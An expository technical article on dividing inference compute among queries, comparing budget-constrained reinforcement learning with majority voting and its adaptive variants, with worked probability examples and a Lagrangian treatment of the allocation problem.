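# Budget-constrained reinforcement learning for allocating inference compute across queries, compared with self-consistency

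## How language models spend compute on a question

Budget-constrained reinforcement learning trains a language model to divide a limited amount of compute among many questions. A model can write a short answer or a long one, and it can attempt a question once or many times. Longer answers and repeated attempts use more compute, so an operator who serves thousands of questions from one budget needs a rule for which questions get more. *Think Smarter not Harder* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method for training a model to apply such a rule, called Inference Budget-Constrained Policy Optimization (IBPO). Self-consistency, or majority voting, is the natural alternative and needs no training. It samples several answers to every question and returns the most frequent one. A fair comparison must give both methods the same amount of compute, which requires a clear account of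 the compute a model uses to answer a question.

### Tokens and samples

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is often a whole common word, but it can also be a fragment of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, until the model emits a marker for the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit. Each token requires another pass through the network, so researchers usually measure inference compute (the computation used for answering rather than training) in generated tokens. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, for example, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) count 8,000 tokens as sixteen times as much compute as 500.

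The program draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Setting T to zero means always taking the highest-scoring token, so the same query (one question or task for the model) should give the same response every time. Above zero, two complete attempts at the same query, called samples, can differ in method and in final answer.

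Because of this randomness, a model has some probability of answering a given query correctly. The average of this probability over a set of test queries is called pass@1, the expected share of queries the model gets right with one response to each. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) uses pass@1 as another name for accuracy.

### The usual tests and the usual models

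Three sets of mathematics problems recur throughout this research. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH500 contains 500 high-school competition problems, each rated from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Its 2024 and 2025 papers have 60 problems in total, so each problem changes the combined score by 1.7 percentage points.

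Large models have little room left to improve on GSM8K and MATH500. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 96.4% on both. The two benchmarks remain informative for small models, which most of this field uses. In Zhu and Li's list of methods that train a model to reason concisely or adaptively, most of the models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), a few have 14 or 32 billion, and an occasional one is larger. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

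Models with 8 billion parameters are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They fail on different questions and write much shorter responses. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), six strong models averaged between about 20,000 and 84,000 output tokens per problem on hard mathematics, depending on the model and the difficulty. A gain on an 8-billion-parameter model is evidence about the method, but a poor forecast of how much the method would improve a frontier system.

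### One longer response or several samples

The first way to spend more compute on a query is to generate a longer response. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit early work on this technique with substantial improvements in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning without any change to the model's parameters. After special training, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also try several approaches and check their own work within a single response. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 553 tokens and 75.4% accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model, compared with 2,704 tokens and 96.4% for DeepSeek-R1. These are different models with different training, so length alone does not explain the gap in accuracy.

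The second way is to sample several responses to the same question. Eight samples of 500 tokens use about as much compute as one response of 4,000 tokens. The model can generate the samples in parallel, but it has to generate the tokens of a long response in order. In a long response, the model can build on its earlier steps and correct them, though Niu and colleagues point out that early errors can also propagate through everything that follows.

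Drawing several independent samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct. If a model answers a query correctly 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of samples. It equals the accuracy of the whole procedure only if there is a reliable way to pick out a correct sample. For a programming task, running the code against tests may be enough. A mathematics problem with no answer key needs another selection rule, and majority voting is the simplest. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups longer reasoning and repeated sampling under inference-time scaling, which means improving performance by using more computation during generation.

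### What a fixed amount does

Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, what 2 plus 3 equals. Its response ran to 901 tokens and contained 13 separate solutions, the first of which reached the correct answer after 39 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues measured the same effect across whole sets of problems. They made two 32-billion-parameter models reason for set lengths, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They appended the word "Wait" when a model began to conclude too early, and inserted the marker that ends the reasoning when it reached the limit. On MATH500, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for Level 1 problems and about 7,500 for Level 5.

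If a Level 1 query and a Level 5 query split 8,500 tokens equally, each gets 4,250. That is more than four times the best length for the Level 1 query, and the extra tokens may do harm. On Level 1 and 2 problems, Zhou and colleagues found that beyond about 2,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The Level 5 query stops at 4,250 tokens, when further reasoning would still have raised its chance of success. Giving 1,000 tokens to the Level 1 query and 7,500 to the Level 5 query uses the same total and gives each a suitable length.

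The example is easy because MATH500 comes with difficulty ratings. Queries from real users don't, so a system has to estimate which ones deserve more compute. Models do some of this unaided, but not very well. In *OckBench* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems, but they also produced long and highly variable responses to problems that they almost never solved. Some of the models in *Measuring Progress* used fewer tokens on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 84,300 tokens on the easiest of four levels and 73,900 on the hardest. Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to where compute should go, because extra tokens don't help on a query that the model will fail at any length.

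According to *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), most existing approaches to inference-time scaling give every test question the same number of samples. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a strategy, such as longer reasoning, voting or search, and deciding how much compute each input should receive. The second decision has to be made whichever strategy is used.

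### A limit on each query and an average budget

The word "budget" covers two different constraints. Write c(x) for the compute that a system spends on query x, and B for the cap.

- A per-query limit requires c(x) ≤ B for every single x.
- An average budget requires only that the mean of c(x) over many queries be at most B.

If B is 4,250 tokens, spending 1,000 on the easy query and 7,500 on the hard one meets the average budget exactly but exceeds the per-query limit. Under that limit, the system cannot use tokens saved on the easy query for the hard one.

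A per-query limit is simple to enforce, since a program can stop generation at B tokens. It also bounds the delay on each answer, which suits cases where somebody is waiting. An average budget suits an operator who pays one bill for all the traffic, but it is harder to meet. The right amount for one query depends on what the others need, and the system usually has to decide before it has seen them all. Average use also depends on the mix of queries, so a rule that averages 4,250 tokens on one mix will exceed that figure on a harder one unless something adjusts it. IBPO uses an average budget. It caps the share of long responses across all queries, but any individual query can still get one.

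### Training with a reward

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model learns from scores on its own responses and does not need example answers to copy.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the query and the action is the complete response. The model itself is the policy, since its parameters determine how probable each response is. A reward is a number that measures how good an action was.

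In each training cycle, a program takes a batch of queries with known answers and samples several responses to each from the current model. A checker gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the query is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a response gets a reward of 1 if the extracted answer is 77, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded responses more likely, and the next cycle starts with the updated model.

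*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, puts several versions of the last step into one form. Leaving out some details, the change to the parameters θ after responses y₁, y₂, … to a query x is proportional to

Σⱼ wⱼ · ∇ log π(yⱼ | x)

Here π(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response yⱼ, and the gradient ∇ log π(yⱼ | x) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. A positive weight wⱼ makes the response more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero leaves it out of the update. Training methods differ largely in how they choose the weights.

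### Two ways to set the weights

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the simplest rule, setting wⱼ to 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. It draws a batch of responses, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per query as typical, sampled at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 so that they vary. Where no answer key exists, a second model can score the responses and select the best. The basic version draws all its responses from the starting model, while an online version draws fresh ones from the model as it changes. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the two versions performed similarly early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. IBPO builds on this family of updates.

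Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, scores each response against the other responses to the same query:

wⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rⱼ is the reward of response j. With the 0/1 reward in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the weights depend only on how many responses in the group are right. Take a group of eight. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the numbers swap: +0.58 for a correct response and −1.73 for a wrong one. A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one, and wrong responses become less likely, which rejection sampling does not bring about directly. When all eight are right, or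 all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the query teaches nothing. For this reason, Lambert notes, many training recipes keep only the queries that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

The full GRPO update also clips the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, though many later recipes drop the penalty. The original experiments drew 64 responses per query, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and GRPO did better than online rejection sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples but not pass@K, the chance that at least one of the K is right, so the model had become more consistent at reaching answers it could already produce.

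Neither rule accounts for compute. A correct response earns a reward of 1 whether it uses 500 tokens or 5,000, so if longer responses are right slightly more often, training on correctness alone will favour them on every query, including easy ones. To train a model to ration its compute, a designer has to penalise compute use in the reward or constrain the policy to a budget.

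## Majority voting and when it stops helping

Because majority voting needs no training, a method that trains a model to ration its compute has to beat it to be worth the trouble. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the technique. They prompted a model to reason step by step, drew m samples at a temperature above zero, and counted only the final answers. If aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, the vote returns

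â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 when sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, and argmax picks the answer with the largest total.

In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose its most probable next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled solutions set the problem up differently, and both reached the correct answer, 25. The correct answer tends to get the most votes because sound solutions agree on it, while mistaken ones can give many different answers.

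With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and a GPT-3 variant's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated closely with accuracy, and later methods use that share to decide when to stop sampling.

Gains of this size date from 2022, when strong models still failed many grade-school problems. Loo, in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), tested Gemini 2.5 models on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and found that using up to 20 samples added only 0.4%. Stronger models make fewer errors, but voting still removes a similar share of them. Althoubi, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), compared one sample with a vote of eight on MATH500. Reasoning models gained 1.1 percentage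 points and conventional models gained 3.5, but voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a query has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each sample is right with probability p. With an odd number n of samples, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

A(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

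Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are right. For three samples, the sum is 3p² − 2p³.

| Accuracy of one sample | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 |

As samples are added, majority voting moves accuracy towards 100% if each sample has a more than 50% chance of being correct, and towards 0% if the chance is below 50%. Accuracy changes slowly when the chance is close to 50%. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that a query with a 60% chance per sample needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy.

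A vote of two does no better than a single sample. If the two samples agree, the vote returns what the first would have returned. If they disagree, the vote is tied, and a random choice between them is right as often as the first sample. The vote is therefore right with probability p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p, where p is the probability that a single sample is right. The same holds with any number of possible wrong answers, so the smallest useful vote has three samples. Two samples can still help in deciding whether to draw more. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, by Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, pairs one response that reasons in words with one that reasons by writing a program, and can stop after those two.

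### Many wrong answers

Voting fails on the query at 0.3 because every wrong sample gives the same answer. Suppose instead that the wrong samples split evenly among seven answers, at 10% each. The right answer is now the most common one, and voting raises accuracy from 0.300 to 0.342 with three samples and 0.434 with five, if ties are broken at random. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a pool of 20 responses, 12 of them wrong, and puts the accuracy of a nine-sample vote at 20.5% if the wrong responses all agree and 97.8% if they all differ. A model's pass@1 is therefore not enough to predict how well voting will work.

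As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, or mode, whether or not it is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting "a mode amplifier". Voting removes the noise of random sampling but not systematic error.

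Wrong answers are especially likely to match on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few options. Reasoning also makes wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, without changing their parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With reasoning on, the rate rose for both models on all five benchmarks, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500. This did little harm to voting overall, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average.

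### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Test sets contain both queries that voting helps and queries that it hurts. Chen, Davis and colleagues (*Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, 2024) call a query easy if a vote over unlimited samples would get it right and hard if it would not. They ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that accuracy often rose with the first few samples and then fell. On AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark, they tracked this pattern up to 1,000 samples. For one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over enough samples would choose the wrong verdict.

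A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Half the queries have a single-sample accuracy of 0.85, the other half have 0.4, and each query has two possible answers. Majority-vote accuracy over the whole set is 0.625 with one sample, 0.646 with three, 0.645 with five and 0.639 with seven, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of samples grows. Most of the easy half's gain comes from the first few samples. The hard half loses accuracy slowly because its single-sample accuracy is close to 0.5, but it keeps losing accuracy after the easy half has almost nothing left to gain.

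Uneven allocation is more accurate on the same budget. Taking one sample for each hard query and five for each easy one averages three per query and gives an accuracy of 0.687, compared with 0.646 for taking three samples for every query. However, it is difficult to tell which queries are hard in this sense, because a 60 to 40 vote split looks the same whether the majority or minority answer is right.

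### Stopping when the votes look decisive

Adaptive stopping draws samples until one answer has a convincing lead. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a version called Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, a program counts the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂, and ignores the rest. It then estimates the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two answers. The calculation starts from the assumption that every split between them is equally plausible and updates it with the votes. The paper writes the result as an integral over a Beta distribution, which for whole numbers of votes reduces to

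P = 1 − Σ C(n + 1, i) / 2ⁿ⁺¹, summed over i from 0 to v₂

where n = v₁ + v₂. Sampling stops when P exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches a cap, typically 40. By this formula, four matching answers are enough (P = 0.969), but three are not (0.938). One dissenting vote raises the requirement to 6–1, and two raise it to 8–2. A query whose votes stay close to even runs all the way to the cap.

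Across 17 datasets and three models, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, and average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. With GPT-3.5 it needed 10 samples on average instead of 40. It can also raise accuracy for a given sample budget. At an average of 10 samples per question, it scored about 3 points higher on GSM8K than plain voting did. The method only reaches the same vote with fewer samples, though, and Aggarwal and colleagues expect it to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

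Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use a simpler test, early-stopping self-consistency, in *Escape Sky-high Cost*. The program draws samples in small groups, or windows, and stops when all the answers in one window agree. They used windows of five with a cap of 40 samples on GSM8K, and windows of eight with a cap of 64 on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. They also ran plain voting with the average number of samples early stopping had used, which shows how much the uneven allocation itself helped.

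| Benchmark and model | Average samples | Early stopping (%) | Plain voting, same average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 8.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-2 7B | 31.2 | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| MATH, GPT-4 | 42.4 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MATH, Llama-2 7B | 62.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

GPT-4 needed 80% fewer samples than the cap on GSM8K and 34% fewer on MATH. Llama-2 7B saved almost no samples on MATH, because a weak model rarely gives the same answer to a hard problem eight times in a row. At equal compute, the accuracy advantage is under one point in every case, because additional votes barely raise accuracy at these sample counts.

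Both rules draw several samples for every query, even the simplest, which can be wasteful. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Make Every Penny Count*, found that only 3.8% of GSM8K questions benefited from a 40-sample vote with GPT-4. Their method, difficulty-adaptive self-consistency, first has the model rank a batch of questions by difficulty, in random groups of eight. It then works down from the hardest, drawing four samples for each question, until 32 questions in a row have produced unanimous answers. Every easier question gets a single sample. For each harder question, the method uses the number of samples that slightly easier questions needed to predict how many to draw, requests them together, and adds more in small steps if the vote remains unclear.

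This cut the cost of plain voting by 65% with GPT-4 and 56% with GPT-3.5, at nearly the same accuracy. Measuring cost in money changes the ranking of the methods, because providers of commercial models charge for the prompt again with each new request. The GSM8K prompts, which include worked examples, averaged 846 tokens, compared with 142 for a GPT-4 response. Adaptive-Consistency requests samples one at a time, so it incurs the prompt charge repeatedly. On MATH with GPT-4, it cost $0.57 per question, compared with $0.42 for a plain vote of 40 samples and $0.31 for the difficulty-adaptive method. Sequential sampling also takes longer than drawing all the samples in parallel.

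### Votes weighted by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally. If a model's confidence in a response carries information about whether it is correct, a weighted vote should need fewer samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their version confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). Each sample i gets a confidence score cᵢ, and its vote has the weight

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

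The answer with the largest total weight wins. A high T makes the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to a plain majority vote, while a low T gives most of the weight to the most confident sample. The best confidence score was the probability that the model assigned to the token 1 when a follow-up prompt of about 20 tokens told it to rate its own response as 0 or 1.

Across nine models and four datasets, weighted voting with ten samples did as well as plain voting with 18.6 on average, using 46% fewer samples. When both used ten samples, weighted voting was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms. Plain voting improves so slowly after ten samples that it needs many more to make up this small difference.

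A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% of its attempts at hard ones, and it reports confidences of 0.95 and 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but every sample for a given question has the same weight, so the vote doesn't change. Weighting requires scores that separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The best score in the CISC experiments ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 62% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Allocating compute across queries would instead require scores that separate easy questions from hard ones.

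DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), instead calculates confidence from the token probabilities. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the confidence at each position as the average negative log-probability of the top few candidate tokens. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, since the other candidates are then very improbable. DeepConf averages this over groups of neighbouring tokens. It uses a few complete warm-up responses to set a threshold, then saves tokens by cutting off any later response whose group confidence drops below that threshold. The completed responses enter a weighted vote, and DeepConf saves whole samples by stopping when agreement passes a set level.

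*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also combines confidence with adaptive stopping. On GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method uses up to 70% less compute than self-consistency without losing accuracy.

Althoubi's results are much less favourable to weighting. Althoubi compared seven confidence-weighted methods with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. These results make a large gain unlikely, but each benchmark had only 83 to 500 problems, too few to detect a 1% gain reliably, so an effect as small as the one in the CISC experiments remains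 possible.

### Sharing one pool of samples

Adaptive-Consistency and early stopping treat each query separately, so their total cost depends on the mix of queries. An operator with a fixed budget would prefer to set the total and divide it among the queries. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, developed a theory of this problem and a method for solving it. A later version appeared at ICML 2026.

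The theory begins with a single query whose most common answer is right. If the model gives that answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the chance that a vote of x samples is wrong is at most about

e^(−mx), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, m is 0.4. With 0.6 and 0.4, m is about 0.02, so majority voting needs roughly twenty times as many samples to be equally reliable.

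Across a dataset, most of the remaining error comes from the queries closest to a tie. When such queries are common, the average error falls only in proportion to 1/√x, so halving it takes four times as many samples. A planner who knew m for every query could make the error fall in proportion to 1/x instead. The best plan gives each query (1/m) · ln(m/λ) samples, or none if m is below λ, where λ is the shadow price of the budget, meaning the gain in total accuracy from one more sample. The number of samples grows as the two leading answers get closer, then falls to zero for the queries nearest a tie, because they would need too many samples for the accuracy they would add.

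Nobody knows m in advance, so the practical method, Blend-ASC, uses the votes collected so far to give each new sample to the query whose leading answer is least secure. It first ranks queries mainly with the test from Adaptive-Consistency, then gradually shifts to one with better guarantees at large sample counts. It needs no tuning and can stop after any number of samples. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the number of samples needed to match a plain majority vote, averaged over six pairings of model and benchmark.

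| Temperature | Plain vote to match | Planner with known m | Adaptive-Consistency | Blend-ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 samples | 4.7× | 5.9× | 6.8× |
| 0.8 | 128 samples | 4.6× | 5.0× | 6.9× |
| 1.0 | 64 samples | 2.5× | 2.6× | 3.1× |
| 1.0 | 128 samples | 3.3× | 2.2× | 4.0× |

Blend-ASC beat even the planner with known m, because a fixed plan can't adjust to the votes as they come in. But Feng and colleagues measured these savings only on queries whose most common answer is right, and selecting those queries requires the answer key. In normal use, queries whose most common answer is wrong also take samples from the pool, and the extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

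### The baseline for a trained allocator

Adaptive stopping already draws more samples for contested queries, where extra samples matter, and it needs no training to do so. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), drawing 16 more samples for each of 201 questions with narrow leads changed the winning answer on 33 of them, including 29 of the 90 questions where the lead was two votes or fewer.

A trained allocator could still improve on Adaptive-Consistency. It might recognise an easy query from the text alone and sample one answer, whereas Adaptive-Consistency needs four matching samples before it stops. Because it trains on answer keys, it might also learn which kinds of query the model consistently gets wrong, while a stopping rule uses only the agreement among samples. On the mixed set above, with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.4, a stopping rule would draw most of its samples on the half with accuracy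 0.4, where voting makes the answers worse.

Comparing the trained allocator with adaptive stopping, when both actually use the same amount of compute, would test whether it has learned either skill. Beating a plain vote with the same number of samples for every query would not show that it has, because Adaptive-Consistency beats that vote too.

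## Dividing a shared budget as an optimisation problem

A trained allocator decides from a query's text how much compute to give it. Its designer first needs to know what the best allocation would be if the effect of compute on every query were known. Zhai, Li and colleagues state this as a constrained optimisation problem in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, and solve it by adding a penalty for each unit of compute.

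### A price on compute

Let Acc(x, b) be the probability that the model answers query x correctly with an amount of compute b, and let C(b) be the cost of that amount. Here b could be a number of samples in a majority vote or a limit on tokens. Plotting Acc(x, b) against b for one query gives the query's response curve. An allocation policy π is a rule that assigns an amount π(x) to every query. The problem is to

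maximise E[Acc(x, π(x))] subject to E[C(π(x))] ≤ B

where E is the average over queries and B is the average budget.

The constraint ties all the queries together, and trying every combination is hopeless. With five possible amounts and 200 queries, there are 5²⁰⁰ allocations.

The Lagrangian gets round this by replacing the constraint with a charge of λ for each unit of compute:

L(π, λ) = E[Acc(x, π(x)) − λ·C(π(x))] + λB

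For a fixed λ, the last term is a constant and nothing else connects one query to another. The best policy at that price therefore makes a separate choice for each query:

b*(x; λ) = argmax_b [Acc(x, b) − λ·C(b)]

A query gets more compute only when the extra accuracy is worth more than that compute. The sampling plan from Feng and colleagues follows this rule. Their error bound falls at a rate of m·e^(−mx) per sample, and setting that rate equal to λ gives their formula for x.

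Everett's 1963 paper, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, established that the multiplier method works for response curves of any shape. Suppose a policy maximises accuracy minus λ times compute, where λ ≥ 0, and uses an amount of compute B₀. If a rival had higher accuracy and used no more than B₀, it would also score higher on this objective, so the first policy would not have been the maximiser. Any policy that maximises the objective for some λ is therefore also the best for the budget it uses. Everett's paper calls the method "fail-safe" because it may not produce a solution for a particular budget, but any solution it does produce is a true one.

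The remaining step is to find the value of λ, the penalty per unit of compute, at which compute use matches B. Any two amounts of compute have a crossover value of λ, equal to the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in compute. The larger amount is better below this value, and the smaller amount is better above it. Raising λ can therefore move a query to a smaller amount but never to a larger one, provided that ties always go to the smaller amount. Average compute use falls or stays the same as λ rises, so Zhai and colleagues find λ by binary search. The search tries a value, adds up the compute used, raises λ if the total is over budget or lowers it if the total is under, and halves the remaining range each time. It only reads a table of estimated accuracies, so it makes no further calls to the model.

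An operator can set λ using past queries and reuse it for new ones. The system can then decide how much compute to give each new query as it arrives, as long as it can predict that query's response curve. If a harder mix of queries pushes compute use above B, the operator raises λ.

These policies fix the amount of compute before drawing the first sample. The optimum of this problem is therefore an upper bound for allocators that decide in advance, but not for methods such as Blend-ASC that adjust the allocation as votes come in.

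### Nine samples for three queries

The three queries in the earlier vote table, with single-sample accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, show how a price divides a budget. Suppose each query can have one, three or five samples and the total budget is nine samples. For the 0.9 query, going from one sample to three adds 0.072 in accuracy, or 0.036 per sample, and going from three to five adds about 0.010 per sample. For the 0.6 query, the same steps add 0.024 and 0.017 per sample. For the 0.3 query, both steps reduce accuracy. The four positive per-sample gains are the crossover prices, and they determine the solution.

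| Price per sample | Samples for the 0.9 query | For the 0.6 query | For the 0.3 query | Total samples | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.036 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.800 |
| 0.024 to 0.036 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.872 |
| 0.017 to 0.024 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.920 |
| 0.010 to 0.017 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1.955 |
| Below 0.010 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1.974 |

Any penalty per sample between about 0.010 and 0.017 results in nine samples, divided as 3, 5 and 1. Average accuracy is 0.652, compared with 0.612 for three samples each. Taking two samples away from the 0.3 query adds 0.084 expected correct answers, while giving two more to the 0.6 query adds only 0.035. Even with no penalty, the 0.3 query would get a single sample.

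### Why the hardest query gets least

According to *Give Up to Get More* (2026), in much of the work on allocating inference compute, researchers rank queries by estimated difficulty and rarely ask when moving compute between them helps. On these three queries, giving harder queries more samples (1, 3 and 5, in order of increasing difficulty) yields an average accuracy of 0.570. That is worse than dividing the nine samples equally, and worse even than taking one sample for each query and leaving six unused.

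Compute should go to the query where the next unit adds the most accuracy, which is often one of medium difficulty. Easy queries have little accuracy left to gain, while very hard ones may gain none, or lose some if their wrong answers agree. Zhai and colleagues saw this pattern on MATH problems from Levels 2 to 4, where a vote over 16 samples helped most at Level 3 for all three models they tested.

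The best division also depends on how the system chooses its final answer. With a reliable checker, the relevant quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one sample is right. For a query with single-sample accuracy p that already has m samples, one more raises this chance by

p·(1 − p)ᵐ

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly gives the next sample to the query with the largest estimated gain of this kind. The gain is greatest at p = 1/(m + 1), so among queries that already have four samples, one with 20% accuracy benefits most from a fifth. If the accuracies of the three queries above were known, the rule would divide nine samples among them as 2, 3 and 4. The 0.3 query would therefore get the most samples with a checker, but it gets the fewest with a majority vote. According to the paper, the gain from this formula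 becomes a worse guide to majority-vote accuracy as samples accumulate.

Allocating samples one at a time works with a checker because each sample adds less than the one before. With a vote, the second sample adds nothing but the third helps, so a program that considered only the next sample would never give any query more than one. The price method avoids this problem by comparing the total numbers of samples each query could get.

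### When no price spends the budget exactly

Zhai and colleagues go further and state that their problem has zero duality gap. For any Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the accuracy of any policy within the budget, because the Lagrangian for such a policy is its accuracy plus λ for every unit of budget it leaves unused. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the best accuracy that a policy within the budget can achieve. If the gap were always zero, some policy would always attain the lowest bound and, according to the paper, binary search would give an exact solution.

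The three queries are a counterexample when the budget is eight samples. As the price falls past 0.017, the total number of samples in the table jumps from seven to nine. The best fixed allocation within the budget uses seven samples and gives 1.920 expected correct answers. Allowing two or four samples per query would not help, since an even-sized vote with ties broken at random is only as accurate as a vote with one sample fewer. The lowest upper bound is 1.937, which occurs at the jump and includes a credit of 0.017 for the unused eighth sample. The gap is therefore about 0.017 expected correct answers, or 0.006 per query.

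Randomising the allocation closes the gap. If a coin toss decides whether the 0.6 query gets three samples or five, the system averages eight samples and 1.937 correct answers, which equals the upper bound.

Allowing these randomised policies turns the problem into a linear programme, which always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted policies. The mistake in the proof is to assume that every corner is a fixed allocation. That would be true without a budget, but the budget constraint creates new corners where one query receives one of two amounts at random, as in the coin toss. The statement holds once the problem permits randomised policies, and Zhai and colleagues use them in practice, mixing two neighbouring allocations at random to hit the budget exactly. Without mixing, one search with a target of 3.0 samples per query ended at 2.835.

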